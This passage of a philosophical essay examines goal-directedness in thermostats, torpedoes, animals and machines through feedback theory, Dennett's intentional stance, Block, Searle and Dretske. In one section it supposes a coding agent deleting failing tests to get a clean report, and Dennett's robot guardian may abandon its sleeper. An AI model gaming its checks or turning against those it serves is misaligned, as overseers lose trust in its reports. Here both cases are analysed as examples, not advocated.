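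Part of the trouble is the phrase "signals from the goal". A thermostat in a cold room compares the present temperature with a setting. It gets no signal from a room at twenty degrees, because no such room exists yet. A torpedo circling a decoy likewise responds to noise, whether or not the noise comes from a ship. The 1943 paper also says that the margin of error controls the behaviour, which describes both devices.

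Feedback does not explain the cat so easily. The cat is sitting still, and no quantity in its surroundings is getting closer to a target. We could release a mouse and see whether the cat pounces, but it might pounce on a small rat too. To say that the cat is waiting for a mouse, and not just resting in a warm spot, we have to refer to what it expects. A method that ignores what is inside the cat can at most gather evidence about those expectations. Scheffler's objection therefore does not refute feedback as an account of thermostats and torpedoes, but it shows that some ends require the ability to represent what is absent.

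### Whose goal does a torpedo miss?

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", the paper that set out the feedback theory, never defines "final condition". The paper says that a clock has none, but a clock that nobody winds runs down and stops. If a final condition is the state in which a process ends, then stopping is the clock's goal, which is as absurd as calling death the goal of a life. If it is the state that the thing was seeking, the definition relies on the idea of purpose, which it was meant to explain.

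Jonas also argued that when a torpedo misses its target, it fails to meet our goal, not one of its own. It follows the laws of physics whether it hits or misses, just as Descartes's badly made clock follows them even when it tells the wrong time.

If an engineer connects the steering the wrong way round, the torpedo will turn away from noise and avoid ships as reliably as other torpedoes find them. Jonas is right that only the navy's wishes make one of these a good torpedo and the other a bad one. But those wishes do not determine which way either one turns. Someone who found a torpedo adrift, and knew nothing about its makers, could discover by experiment whether it steered towards noise or away from it. Steering towards a certain state is therefore a fact about the torpedo, because of its feedback, but feedback does not make reaching that state good for the torpedo. Jonas thought that having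 an end of one's own requires needs, which torpedoes do not have.

Nahas agrees with Jonas. He argues that extrinsic purpose always depends on somebody with purposes of their own, so a theory that models all purpose on machines leaves out the agent who has those purposes. This seems right about what the torpedo is for. It is less convincing as an objection to the feedback theory as a whole, because one can ask what a device steers towards without asking who benefits. Rosenblueth and colleagues invited the objection by using "purposeful" to cover both what a device is for and what it steers towards.

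### A marble in a bowl

Other philosophers tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without relying on a final condition. In 1953 Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined this with persistence, the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. Lee and McShea illustrate both with a torpedo. It is persistent if it turns back towards the ship after the sound of passing whales has drawn it off course. It is plastic if it can find the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

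These tests correctly exclude the arrow, which has neither property once it is in the air. They also exclude the ordinary clock as a seeker of the right time. But a marble in a bowl passes them, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and comes back if someone flicks it away. The clock that runs down is similar, since it will stop wherever its hands are.

Few people would say that a marble has a goal. The 1943 classification can exclude it as passive, but after the reply to Taylor it is hard to see why a compass needle should count as having a goal if a marble does not. Braithwaite's criterion of plasticity alone does not exclude the marble either.

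In Nagel's view, a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to changes in one another to correct a deviation. He excludes the marble because it has no such parts. When the ship moves, its sound reaches the torpedo from a different angle, and the microphones, circuits and rudder together bring the torpedo back on course.

Nagel's condition marks a real difference between the torpedo and the marble, even if he added it just to exclude the marble. If someone cut the wire between the microphones and the rudder, the torpedo would still run but would no longer home. Someone could also reverse the connection or tune the microphones to a different noise. The marble has no separate correcting mechanism to remove or reset, because the slope it rolls on is also what brings it back.

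The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's account leaves out impossible goals. As Lee and McShea explain, Nagel requires that the system be able to adjust itself to reach the goal. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians have since proved impossible. These people had a goal, even though no adjustment could have brought them to it. As with Scheffler's cat, the account works for devices that regulate something but fails for people who have in mind something that cannot happen.

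Lee and McShea propose measuring persistence and plasticity rather than continuing to look for a definition. They measure persistence by how much more likely a thing is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance. They measure plasticity by comparing how much the thing's path lengthens as it starts further from the goal with how much a straight path would lengthen. They applied these measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two properties are partly independent. They conclude that goal-directedness may be a matter of degree and may have more than one component.

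This is useful for comparing things that we already agree have goals. It cannot settle whether the marble has one, and Lee and McShea do not claim that it can, since they set no score above which a thing counts as goal-directed. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup would go directly to the bottom from any side and so score very well on both measures. In a dry, slippery bowl, it would keep rolling past the bottom and up the other side, moving away from its supposed goal almost as often as towards it. Adding syrup would therefore raise the marble's scores, but it would be strange if it also gave the marble a goal.

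### Guidance from a surrounding field

Unlike Nagel, Babcock and McShea (2021) argue in *An externalist teleology* that a goal-directed thing is always guided from outside, by something larger that surrounds it, which they call a field. The torpedo moves within the sound field of the target ship, a bacterium moves within a chemical gradient, and some sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. A field can also be a solid structure, like the balloon wall that keeps gas molecules in.

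The theory distinguishes guidance from mechanism. The torpedo's electronics are necessary for homing, but they contain no information about where the ship is. Young sunflowers, which turn to follow the sun during the day, also need genes and cells that can bend the stem. But they stop turning from east to west under a fixed lamp in a greenhouse, so the direction must come from the light. The theory is meant as an observation about how goal-directed things work, not a definition of them.

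Aristotle thought that artefacts get their direction from outside, while natural things have an internal source of direction. Babcock and McShea think he was wrong about natural things, which they say also get their direction from outside. This puts them close to Aquinas, who also thought that mindless things need external direction. But they hold that a sound or a gradient can provide this direction, so they would reject his inference that it must come from an intelligence.

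They are right that homing depends on information from outside, as the numerical example shows, but the sound field does not determine the goal by itself. In the same field, the torpedo with the reversed connection goes the opposite way from a normal one, and a fish may neither approach the ship nor avoid it. The field carries information about where the ship is, and the mechanism determines whether that is a place to approach, avoid or ignore, so an explanation of the torpedo's goal needs both.

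The theory also seems to count the marble as goal-directed again, since the bowl surrounds it and directs it to the bottom. McShea and Babcock accept something like this in a later magazine essay, *Elusive but everywhere*, where they include falling rocks among the goal-directed things that fields guide. Anyone who thinks that neither rocks nor marbles have goals will see this as a reason to keep Nagel's condition. Absent goals are a problem for this theory too, because a mouse that does not exist produces no field. On his research page, *Recent Research*, McShea extends the theory to human wants by treating thoughts and behaviour as what a field directs, but he calls this application speculative.

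### Chess programs and agents in a loop

A traditional chess program meets the tests of persistence and plasticity within a game. It pursues checkmate from many positions, and when the opponent spoils one plan, it calculates another. It also predicts much further ahead than a cat does. A spider also gets feedback by touch as it builds its web.

A language model that completes one text and stops is more like the archer's arrow, at least with respect to the user's aim, because nothing that happens afterwards can change what it wrote. Running the model in a loop with tools adds the missing feedback. An agent repairing a program can run the tests, find that six fail, change the code, and run them again. If the failures drop to three and then to none, the agent has reduced an error much as the homing torpedo does, and a different bug would have led it to make different changes.

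But the number of failed tests is only a signal, like the noise of a propeller. If an agent deleted the failing tests, the number would drop to zero while the program stayed broken, much as a torpedo can follow a decoy's noise and miss the ship. As long as the agent only repairs code, its behaviour fits the goal of a working program and the goal of a clean test report equally well. An observer could find out which goal fits better by giving the agent a case where deleting a test is easier than fixing the code.

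## The intentional stance: treating a system as if it had reasons

To find out whether an agent is trying to produce a working program or only a clean test report, an observer can predict its next actions from each goal and see which predictions come true. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, built a theory on this method. He calls a thing an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from.

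### Three ways to predict a chess computer

His main example is a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means working from the actual state of the circuits and the laws of nature. He would have to trace every electrical effect of his own move until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many details. The physical stance is more useful when something has gone wrong, since anyone can predict that a flooded computer won't play chess.

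The player could instead take the design stance and assume the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If he had the program, he could follow its instructions himself and arrive at the same move. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock. They expect it to ring at the set time without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move and expecting the computer to make it. Suppose the player has left his queen where a knight can take it without loss. Even if he knows nothing about circuits or programming, he can be fairly sure that the computer will take it.

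Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure in steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have. These are mostly the truths that matter to its interests and that it has been in a position to learn.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. An animal ought to want food and safety, and a chess computer ought to want checkmate and, as a means to that, the opponent's pieces.
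4. Predict that it will do what best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

People take the intentional stance so easily that they hardly notice it. Even those who have never watched a mouse in a laboratory know that a mouse will go right if it sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right.

The intentional stance often fails to pick out a single action. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen legal moves are reasonable, and the stance may not be enough to predict which one a player will choose, though it rules out most of the others. The method also depends on how well the predictor can work out what is rational. Modern chess programs beat every human player, so a human opponent can be much more confident that the program will win than that it will make any particular move.

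### The arrow, the clock and the torpedo

Aquinas similarly describes the arrow as going straight to its target as though it were endowed with reason. He attributes that reason to the archer, whereas Dennett asks only whether we predict the arrow better by treating it as if it had reasons.

We can predict where an arrow will land from its speed and angle, and assuming that it wants to hit the target doesn't help. If the target moves, that assumption even leads us to the wrong prediction, because an arrow that wanted to hit the target would turn. The intentional stance doesn't help with an ordinary clock either, since we can predict it perfectly well by assuming that it works.

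By contrast, someone who credits a homing torpedo with a desire to reach a ship will correctly expect it to turn north when the ship does, even if he knows nothing about its wiring. A decoy makes it harder to say what the torpedo wants. We could say that it wants ships and mistakes the decoy for one, or that it just wants noise. Either desire would explain its first turn towards the decoy. But the torpedo keeps circling until its power runs out, and the desire for noise fits this better, since something that wanted ships and could learn from experience would presumably give up sooner.

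### Does the thermostat believe anything?

In 1971 Dennett said only that we can predict the chess computer by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. In *True Believers* he argues further that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense, because being a believer involves nothing more.

The intentional stance seems to make believers of some very simple things, and Dennett accepts the thermostat as a limiting case. We might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he thinks even this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it "believes" that something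 is too far in one direction or the other.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and it buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the same mechanism could do, and so more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and this room. Dennett sees no point in this series at which belief suddenly begins. People are much further along it than thermostats, but he thinks the difference is one of degree.

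One could object that this makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who understands the thermostat doesn't need to mention its beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians might be clever enough to predict everything we do from physics alone. It would be strange if we stopped having beliefs because such observers existed.

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors and still miss something. Unless they saw that he was ordering shares, they would not know that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we can choose whether to take it.

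### Patterns that shorten the description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says more precisely what the Martians would miss. He considers a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Someone could transmit it in 900 bits, one for each dot. But if every row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, they can send that rule instead.

A pattern with a few errors can still be described briefly. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so if nine dots break the rule, listing them adds only 90 bits, and the whole message is still much shorter than 900 bits. If every dot is random, there is almost certainly no shorter message. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing them in full, even if nobody has found that description.

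Dennett applies the intentional stance to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows one simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours switched on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such groups. That computer could play chess, though it might need some ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next chess move by applying the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the move in his head, but would sometimes be wrong.

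Philosophers have asked whether beliefs on this account are just useful fictions. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps us predict when the chair will tip over, though it isn't a piece of the chair that anyone could cut out. He also contrasts the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers find patterns everywhere, but no one has got rich by betting on those patterns, "only by selling the patterns to others". If people could reliably win bets by treating a system as if it had beliefs, the obvious explanation would be that talk of its beliefs describes something real.

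The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, a kind of sentence written in an inner language. Dennett doesn't rule out such structures, but he denies that beliefs require them. In an earlier essay he recalls a programmer who complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to know, but nothing in the program stated such a principle. The habit resulted from many other instructions working together. A bird's wings similarly conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

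If beliefs and desires are patterns with some noise, as this position holds, two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour. In Dennett's example, two observers ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions are about equally successful overall, but one predicts that she will kill herself and the other that she will not. Dennett holds that even if she does, this need not show that the first observer had found her real beliefs, because his predictions may have failed just as often elsewhere. This is hard to accept about a person, because it seems that Ella either had been thinking of suicide or had not, however well each observer predicted her behaviour.

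Millhouse (2021) also finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs. He proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to interpret it that way. This excludes cases in which the interpreter supplies most of the pattern. For example, someone with a long enough code book could read a game of chess into the positions of leaves on a tree, but the game would come from the code book.

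### Stones, lecterns and Bennett's condition

Dennett himself raises the objection that if we may credit anything with beliefs and desires, we may credit furniture with them. His example is the lectern at which he is speaking. Perhaps it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. We could explain a stone's stillness in the same way, by saying that it wants to stay where it is.

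He answers that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the belief and desire to fit. This is a good answer, and the idea of compression strengthens it, because "it stays where it is" is a shorter description than any story about wanting to stay at the centre of civilisation.

It does not clearly exclude the thermostat, however. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should exclude it and already has the means to do so. Bennett says we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and moves them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of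 movement, so although we could say that the animal wants food and thinks there is some nearby, we can describe everything it does without mentioning food.

Another animal may dig, chase, climb or wait, in response to smells, sounds and tracks. In each case it is in a situation where it could get food, or one that resembles such a situation, and it does something that would be likely to get it. The cases have nothing else in common, neither a stimulus nor a movement, so we need the idea of getting food to group them together. This gives us a reason to ascribe a desire for food to the animal.

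Bennett uses the same condition to decide what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To tell which, we would need cases in which the right response to a leopard was something other than climbing. If the monkey also called in those cases, only the first desire would unify its behaviour.

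The thermostat fails Bennett's test because it does one thing in response to one quantity. The homing torpedo does little better, since a difference in noise always moves the rudder in the same way. The chess program passes, because the positions in which it gives up a piece, advances a pawn or retreats have little in common except that each move helps it win. The program always plays the move with the highest score, which a programmer could say is something else these positions have in common, but this describes only one program. Other programs search and score differently, and what they share with human players is that they are all trying to win.

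Bennett points out that Dennett sometimes seems to rely on such a condition, for example when he admits that a very simple mechanical explanation counts against an elaborate one in terms of belief. But Dennett never made it part of his theory. I think most readers of the thermostat example would agree that he should have, because the condition explains why ascribing beliefs to a thermostat seems wrong without requiring a sharp line between thermostats and people. As Bennett says, the condition is a matter of degree, but some things can still fail to meet it at all.

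### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people are often irrational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little change. A strict follower of the stance would look for a belief or desire that made this rational, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat. Stich's own first thought is that the boy is not very good at sums yet.

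The objection is serious because the boy's mistake is ordinary and we easily describe it in terms of what he believes and wants. He wants to give the right change and believes he has. Yet an ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could never get a sum wrong. Stich concludes that if we replaced our everyday idea of belief with one that assumes ideal rationality, we could no longer describe such failings or explain how people overcome them.

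Some of Dennett's early remarks are open to this criticism. He wrote that we begin by assuming a person is rational, and that when our predictions fail, we first suppose that the person has missed some information or wants something else. If the person becomes too unpredictable, we give up the intentional stance and use the design stance instead, as the staff of an asylum may do with a patient. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we should start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as necessary. He thinks there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs.

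He also argues from evolution that natural selection should have produced creatures whose beliefs are mostly true, because false beliefs get animals killed. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid all similar-looking berries, even if most are harmless. When other food is plentiful, its many false beliefs about berries do it little harm.

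Stich is right about the boy, but revising downwards partly answers his objection. A chess player who knows that a program looks only six moves ahead will not expect it to avoid a trap that closes on the eighth. He still assumes that it wants to win, and predicts the best move it could find within six. Likewise, we can predict the boy's errors if we know which sums he finds hard. These predictions combine a goal with some knowledge of how the agent works, so the stances are less separate in practice than Dennett's account suggests. Stich himself wants to keep something like the concept of an intentional system, but without the ideal of rationality.

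### The right moves for the wrong reasons

Dennett concedes that we can't infer how a system works inside from the success of predictions made from the intentional stance. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works inside, so two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances while only one of them was intelligent.

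He argues partly from how easily people are fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words in what people typed and gave a stock reply to the highest-ranked one. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so ELIZA would answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the person's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

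ELIZA breaks down under careful questioning, so Block imagines a machine that does not. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all the lines so far and prints the next one. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

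No one could build Block's machine. If there were only a thousand sensible things for a judge to type at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns could go in 10<sup>90</sup> different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. In *True Believers*, Dennett uses this kind of explosion, without mentioning Block, to argue that a brain of limited size can respond to so many different situations only because it represents them compactly and flexibly. So anything that really could converse about whatever came up would need the right sort of internal structure. Block can accept all this, since his machine only needs to be conceivable to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things.

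Chess endgame tables are a small version of Block's machine. They record the outcome, with best play, of every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that consults them can play these positions perfectly without looking more than one move ahead. From the intentional stance, we would predict its moves as we would those of a program that calculates, by assuming that it wants checkmate and knows how to get there. Bennett's condition would not distinguish the two programs either. But the tables have no entries for positions with eight pieces, while the other program can still calculate. Two systems can therefore be equally predictable in every case anyone has tried and then behave very differently in a new one, and the way to foresee this is to examine how they work.

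The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case in *Sense and Content* (1983), in which a human body has radio equipment in place of its brain. A computer on Mars stores an enormous list of what a typical person would do after every possible history of stimulation, and uses the list to control the body. We could predict the body's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but it seems wrong to say that the body has them.

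Aquinas would see this body as a complicated arrow, because its orderly motion comes from somewhere else. Dennett could reply that the intentional system is the body together with the computer that controls it. That reply would work if a person were controlling the body remotely. But in Peacocke's case the controller is another list, so the same problem arises as with Block's machine.

Dennett approaches such cases as an engineer would. In the 1990s he worked with a group at MIT that was building a humanoid robot called Cog. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, remarks that the group would not care if a philosopher told them Cog lacked some essential ingredient of mind, unless the philosopher could show that without it Cog would blunder about or fail to learn. This is a fair demand of philosophers who say that something is missing but cannot say what. It works less well against Block, who says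 exactly what is missing: his machine never works anything out. Its replies make sense because the programmers worked them out beforehand, so the pattern in its conversation, though real, is a record of their reasoning.

### Does the stance presuppose what it should explain?

Dennett never thought the intentional stance could explain intelligence. Someone who explains a chess move by what the computer wants and knows has assumed that the computer is rational, which is what needed explaining. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan. A scientist who speaks of one part of the brain sending a "message" to another has borrowed a reader intelligent enough to understand it, and must repay the loan by showing how simple mechanisms do the reader's job.

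Programmers can explain why the intentional stance works for a chess program by pointing to the code. For animals, Dennett relies on natural selection, which he says designed them to believe and want roughly what they should. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe objected in 2001 that this is circular. As Vermaas and colleagues report his argument, biologists can speak of design in nature only by treating natural selection as a designer, and Dennett does write about what "Mother Nature" had in mind. But treating something as a designer means taking the intentional stance towards it, so Dennett is using the stance to explain why the stance works.

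Vermaas and colleagues try to avoid the circularity by distinguishing two kinds of design stance. An archaeologist who asks what the makers of an ancient vessel intended must ascribe beliefs and desires to them. An engineer who finds that a spark from a light switch set off a gas explosion can say that the switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anyone meant it to. Ratcliffe's charge applies only to the archaeologist's kind of design stance.

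This helps less than it seems to. On their account, the engineer assigns the switch its function in view of her own goals or values. This removes the designer but still relies on the engineer's purposes. If functions in nature were like this, a heart would be for pumping blood only because biologists took an interest in pumping.

Dennett could give a better reply if functions come from a history of selection, as Millikan and Neander hold. Talk of what Mother Nature wanted is then shorthand for that history. Selection need not have involved a mind just because biologists need minds to describe it.

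Bennett agrees that there is some link between evolution and our ideas of belief and desire, but he denies Dennett's claim that we need to know what evolution designed an animal to do before we can say what it believes or wants. People ascribed beliefs and desires to animals for thousands of years before they knew of natural selection, by watching how the animals behaved in different surroundings. Millikan's answer, as Vermaas and colleagues present it, is that history gives us a reason to expect the behaviour to continue. If a creature had come to act rationally by accident, we would be foolish to count on its doing so tomorrow. Both points seem right. We can tell from behaviour that there is a pattern now, but we need some idea of what produces it to trust it in new situations.

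### How readily people see purpose

People readily ascribe purposes, even to moving shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved about near a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and escaped from one another.

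Training in science weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, asked chemists, geoscientists and physicists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some had unlimited time, and others had about three seconds for each. The scientists with little time accepted more of the false purpose-based explanations, although they still did well on control questions. They accepted fewer than students and members of the public did, but a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars.

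Conversation prompts people even more strongly to treat a system as if it had reasons. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges chose the language model GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of human character. They chose ELIZA, which was about sixty years old, 23 per cent of the time, even though they knew that one partner was a program.

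None of these experiments tested whether the ascriptions predict anything. Heider and Simmel's students told their stories after the film had ended, so the stories only had to fit what they had already seen, as with the lectern. A better test would be to stop the film halfway, ask where the large triangle will go next, and compare the answers with those of people who predict only from its speed and direction. The explanation about trees is easy to test. If trees produced oxygen for the sake of animals, we might expect them to produce less where there were no animals. They don't, because oxygen is a by-product of the way they make sugar from sunlight.

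A judge who took ELIZA for a person would also go wrong if he relied on that belief. He might mention that his father had died in March and, a few minutes later, ask which month it had been. A person who had been listening would say March, but ELIZA would look for a key word in the question.

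## When a purpose would be the machine's own

Anyone who treats ELIZA as a listener is soon disappointed, whereas expecting a good chess program to go for checkmate works well. Someone can accept this and still insist that the goal belongs to the programmers rather than the program. Philosophers have proposed three conditions for a purpose to be a machine's own. Some say that nobody else can have given the machine the purpose, others that the machine must have learned it, and others that the machine must have something to gain or lose.

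### Searle's Chinese room

A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and so is the sentence "It is raining". Philosophers call this property intentionality. The sentence has it only because English speakers use those words in that way, so its intentionality is derived. A belief doesn't seem to depend on users like this, and if it doesn't, its intentionality is original. A goal is about whatever would fulfil it, so we can also ask whether a goal's intentionality is original or derived.

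The American philosopher John Searle thought that the computers of his day had only the derived kind of purpose. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) observes that people say an automatic door knows when to open. He thinks they talk this way because our tools extend our purposes, and that it doesn't show that the door knows anything.

Searle's main argument is a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when characters of certain shapes come in. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are a story and some questions about it, or that the ones he hands out are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does nothing that he isn't doing.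 Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The argument covers neural networks too, although nobody wrote their weights. A person with enough paper and time could do all the multiplications by hand.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle argued that he would still not understand Chinese.

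This answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose the man memorises a chess program as rules for turning one string of numbers into another. He has no idea that he is playing chess, yet his moves beat grandmasters, and the best explanation of why he gave up a bishop is that doing so leads to checkmate. His ignorance is therefore a poor guide to what the process he carries out is doing. Asking him can't settle whether anything in him understands chess, though the example doesn't show that anything does.

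Searle gives a similar answer to people who would put the computer in a robot with a camera and motors. Without knowing it, the man in the room could receive characters from the camera and hand out others that move the robot's legs. He could also sit inside a homing torpedo and steer it by following rules for strings of numbers. The torpedo would still turn towards a ship's noise, though he would know nothing about the ship.

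Searle says a man-made machine obviously could think if its makers duplicated whatever in the brain produces thought, and he allows that a different chemistry might also produce it. But he rejects the idea that the right program is enough for thought, whatever hardware runs it.

### The vending machine that went to Panama

Dennett replied to Searle in an essay of the 1980s. They disagree about people even more than about machines, but Dennett starts with a machine, an American drinks dispenser that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the dispenser goes into a certain state and releases a drink. It responds in the same way to anything of the right size, weight and material, including some worthless metal discs. We say that the dispenser makes a mistake when it accepts a disc, but this is a mistake only because its owners wanted a detector of quarters.

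Suppose someone ships the dispenser to Panama without altering it. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines couldn't distinguish the two. If the local drinks company chose this dispenser because it accepts quarter-balboas, then its state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and a US quarter counts as a fake. If the dispenser reached Panama by accident, its insides are the same, but the state its first coin causes there means nothing, because nobody has yet given the machine the new job.

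Searle could agree with all of this, since it is a standard case of derived intentionality. Dennett makes the surprising claim that human minds are no different in principle. He imagines that Jones, who knows horses, is suddenly on a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he forms a belief that could be described as a false belief that it is a horse or a true belief that it is one of the local animals. Searle and Fodor would insist that Jones must really have one of these beliefs, or else that the journey has left him with neither. Dennett thinks that once we know Jones's history and how he would behave, there may be nothing further to find out about what he believes.

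### A robot to guard a sleeper

Dennett's argument starts with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. He can't rely on his descendants to look after it. He could build a fixed installation, but somebody might want to put a motorway there. So he builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger.

He will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have the same idea, so the robot may have to compete or ally with other robots. It may start projects that take a century, and some of them may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to abandon him.

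People who think that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot merely acts as if it were planning. Dennett then points out that we are in the robot's position. Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a thing can think and plan only because a design process shaped it to serve something else, then its intentionality is derived.
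2. Natural selection shaped human brains to serve genes.
3. So human intentionality is derived, just like the robot's.

The first premise treats two different processes alike. An engineer builds his or her own purposes into the robot, but genes have no purposes and natural selection has no foresight, as Dennett himself stresses. A defender of original intentionality can therefore say that selection produced our purposes without deriving them from any earlier purposes.

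Dennett answers that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, since there were reasons why some designs succeeded even though nobody thought of those reasons. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett recalls a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd. But a process can produce good designs without being about anything, so giving natural selection intentionality of its own seems unnecessary.

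The robot is more convincing as an objection to the idea that a thing's origin determines whether its purposes are its own. If an unplanned process produced an exact copy of the sleeper's robot, the two robots would make the same plans and respond in the same way to every danger. It would be strange if the accidental one had purposes of its own and the other lacked them just because people had built it. Searle could agree, since his objection doesn't depend on the robot being man-made.

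Dropping the condition about origin removes one reason to deny that clocks, torpedoes and trained agents have purposes of their own, but it doesn't give us a reason to say that they do. An ordinary clock still doesn't steer towards anything. A torpedo that circles a decoy and a robot that abandons its sleeper aren't doing what their makers wanted, but that doesn't make the goal the machine's own. A gun that always shoots to the left also fails to do what its makers wanted, even though it has no goal.

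Dennett also concludes that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. That is a lot to accept, and the robot example doesn't require us to. We can say that a thing's purposes may be its own wherever they came from and still think there is a fact about what they are.

### Where Aquinas and Dennett part

Aquinas also denied that a purpose has to originate in the thing that has it, since a root's tendency comes from God but still belongs to the root. Gaine quotes Aquinas's comparison of God with a craftsman who uses an axe. The craftsman applies the axe to cutting, sometimes without having given it its form, whereas God gives creatures their forms and keeps them in existence.

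The comparison with Dennett fails because Aquinas requires more from the source of a purpose. Aquinas thought that a clockmaker can't give a clock a purpose of its own, because he only rearranges existing materials. But natural selection also works on existing materials, so by Aquinas's standard our purposes could not be our own if selection were their only source.

Dennett has no equivalent of the natures that Aquinas thinks God gives things, and sees only more and less sophisticated products of design. They also disagree about whether there is always an answer to what a thing is for. Aquinas traces every natural end to an intellect that intended it, while Dennett traces ours to a process without intentions. So for Dennett, when two accounts of a thing's purpose fit equally well, no original intention exists to settle which is right.

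### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that what matters is how a thing comes to behave as it does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for a piece of behaviour to count as an action. In simpler words:

1. The system has an inner state that goes with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
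3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

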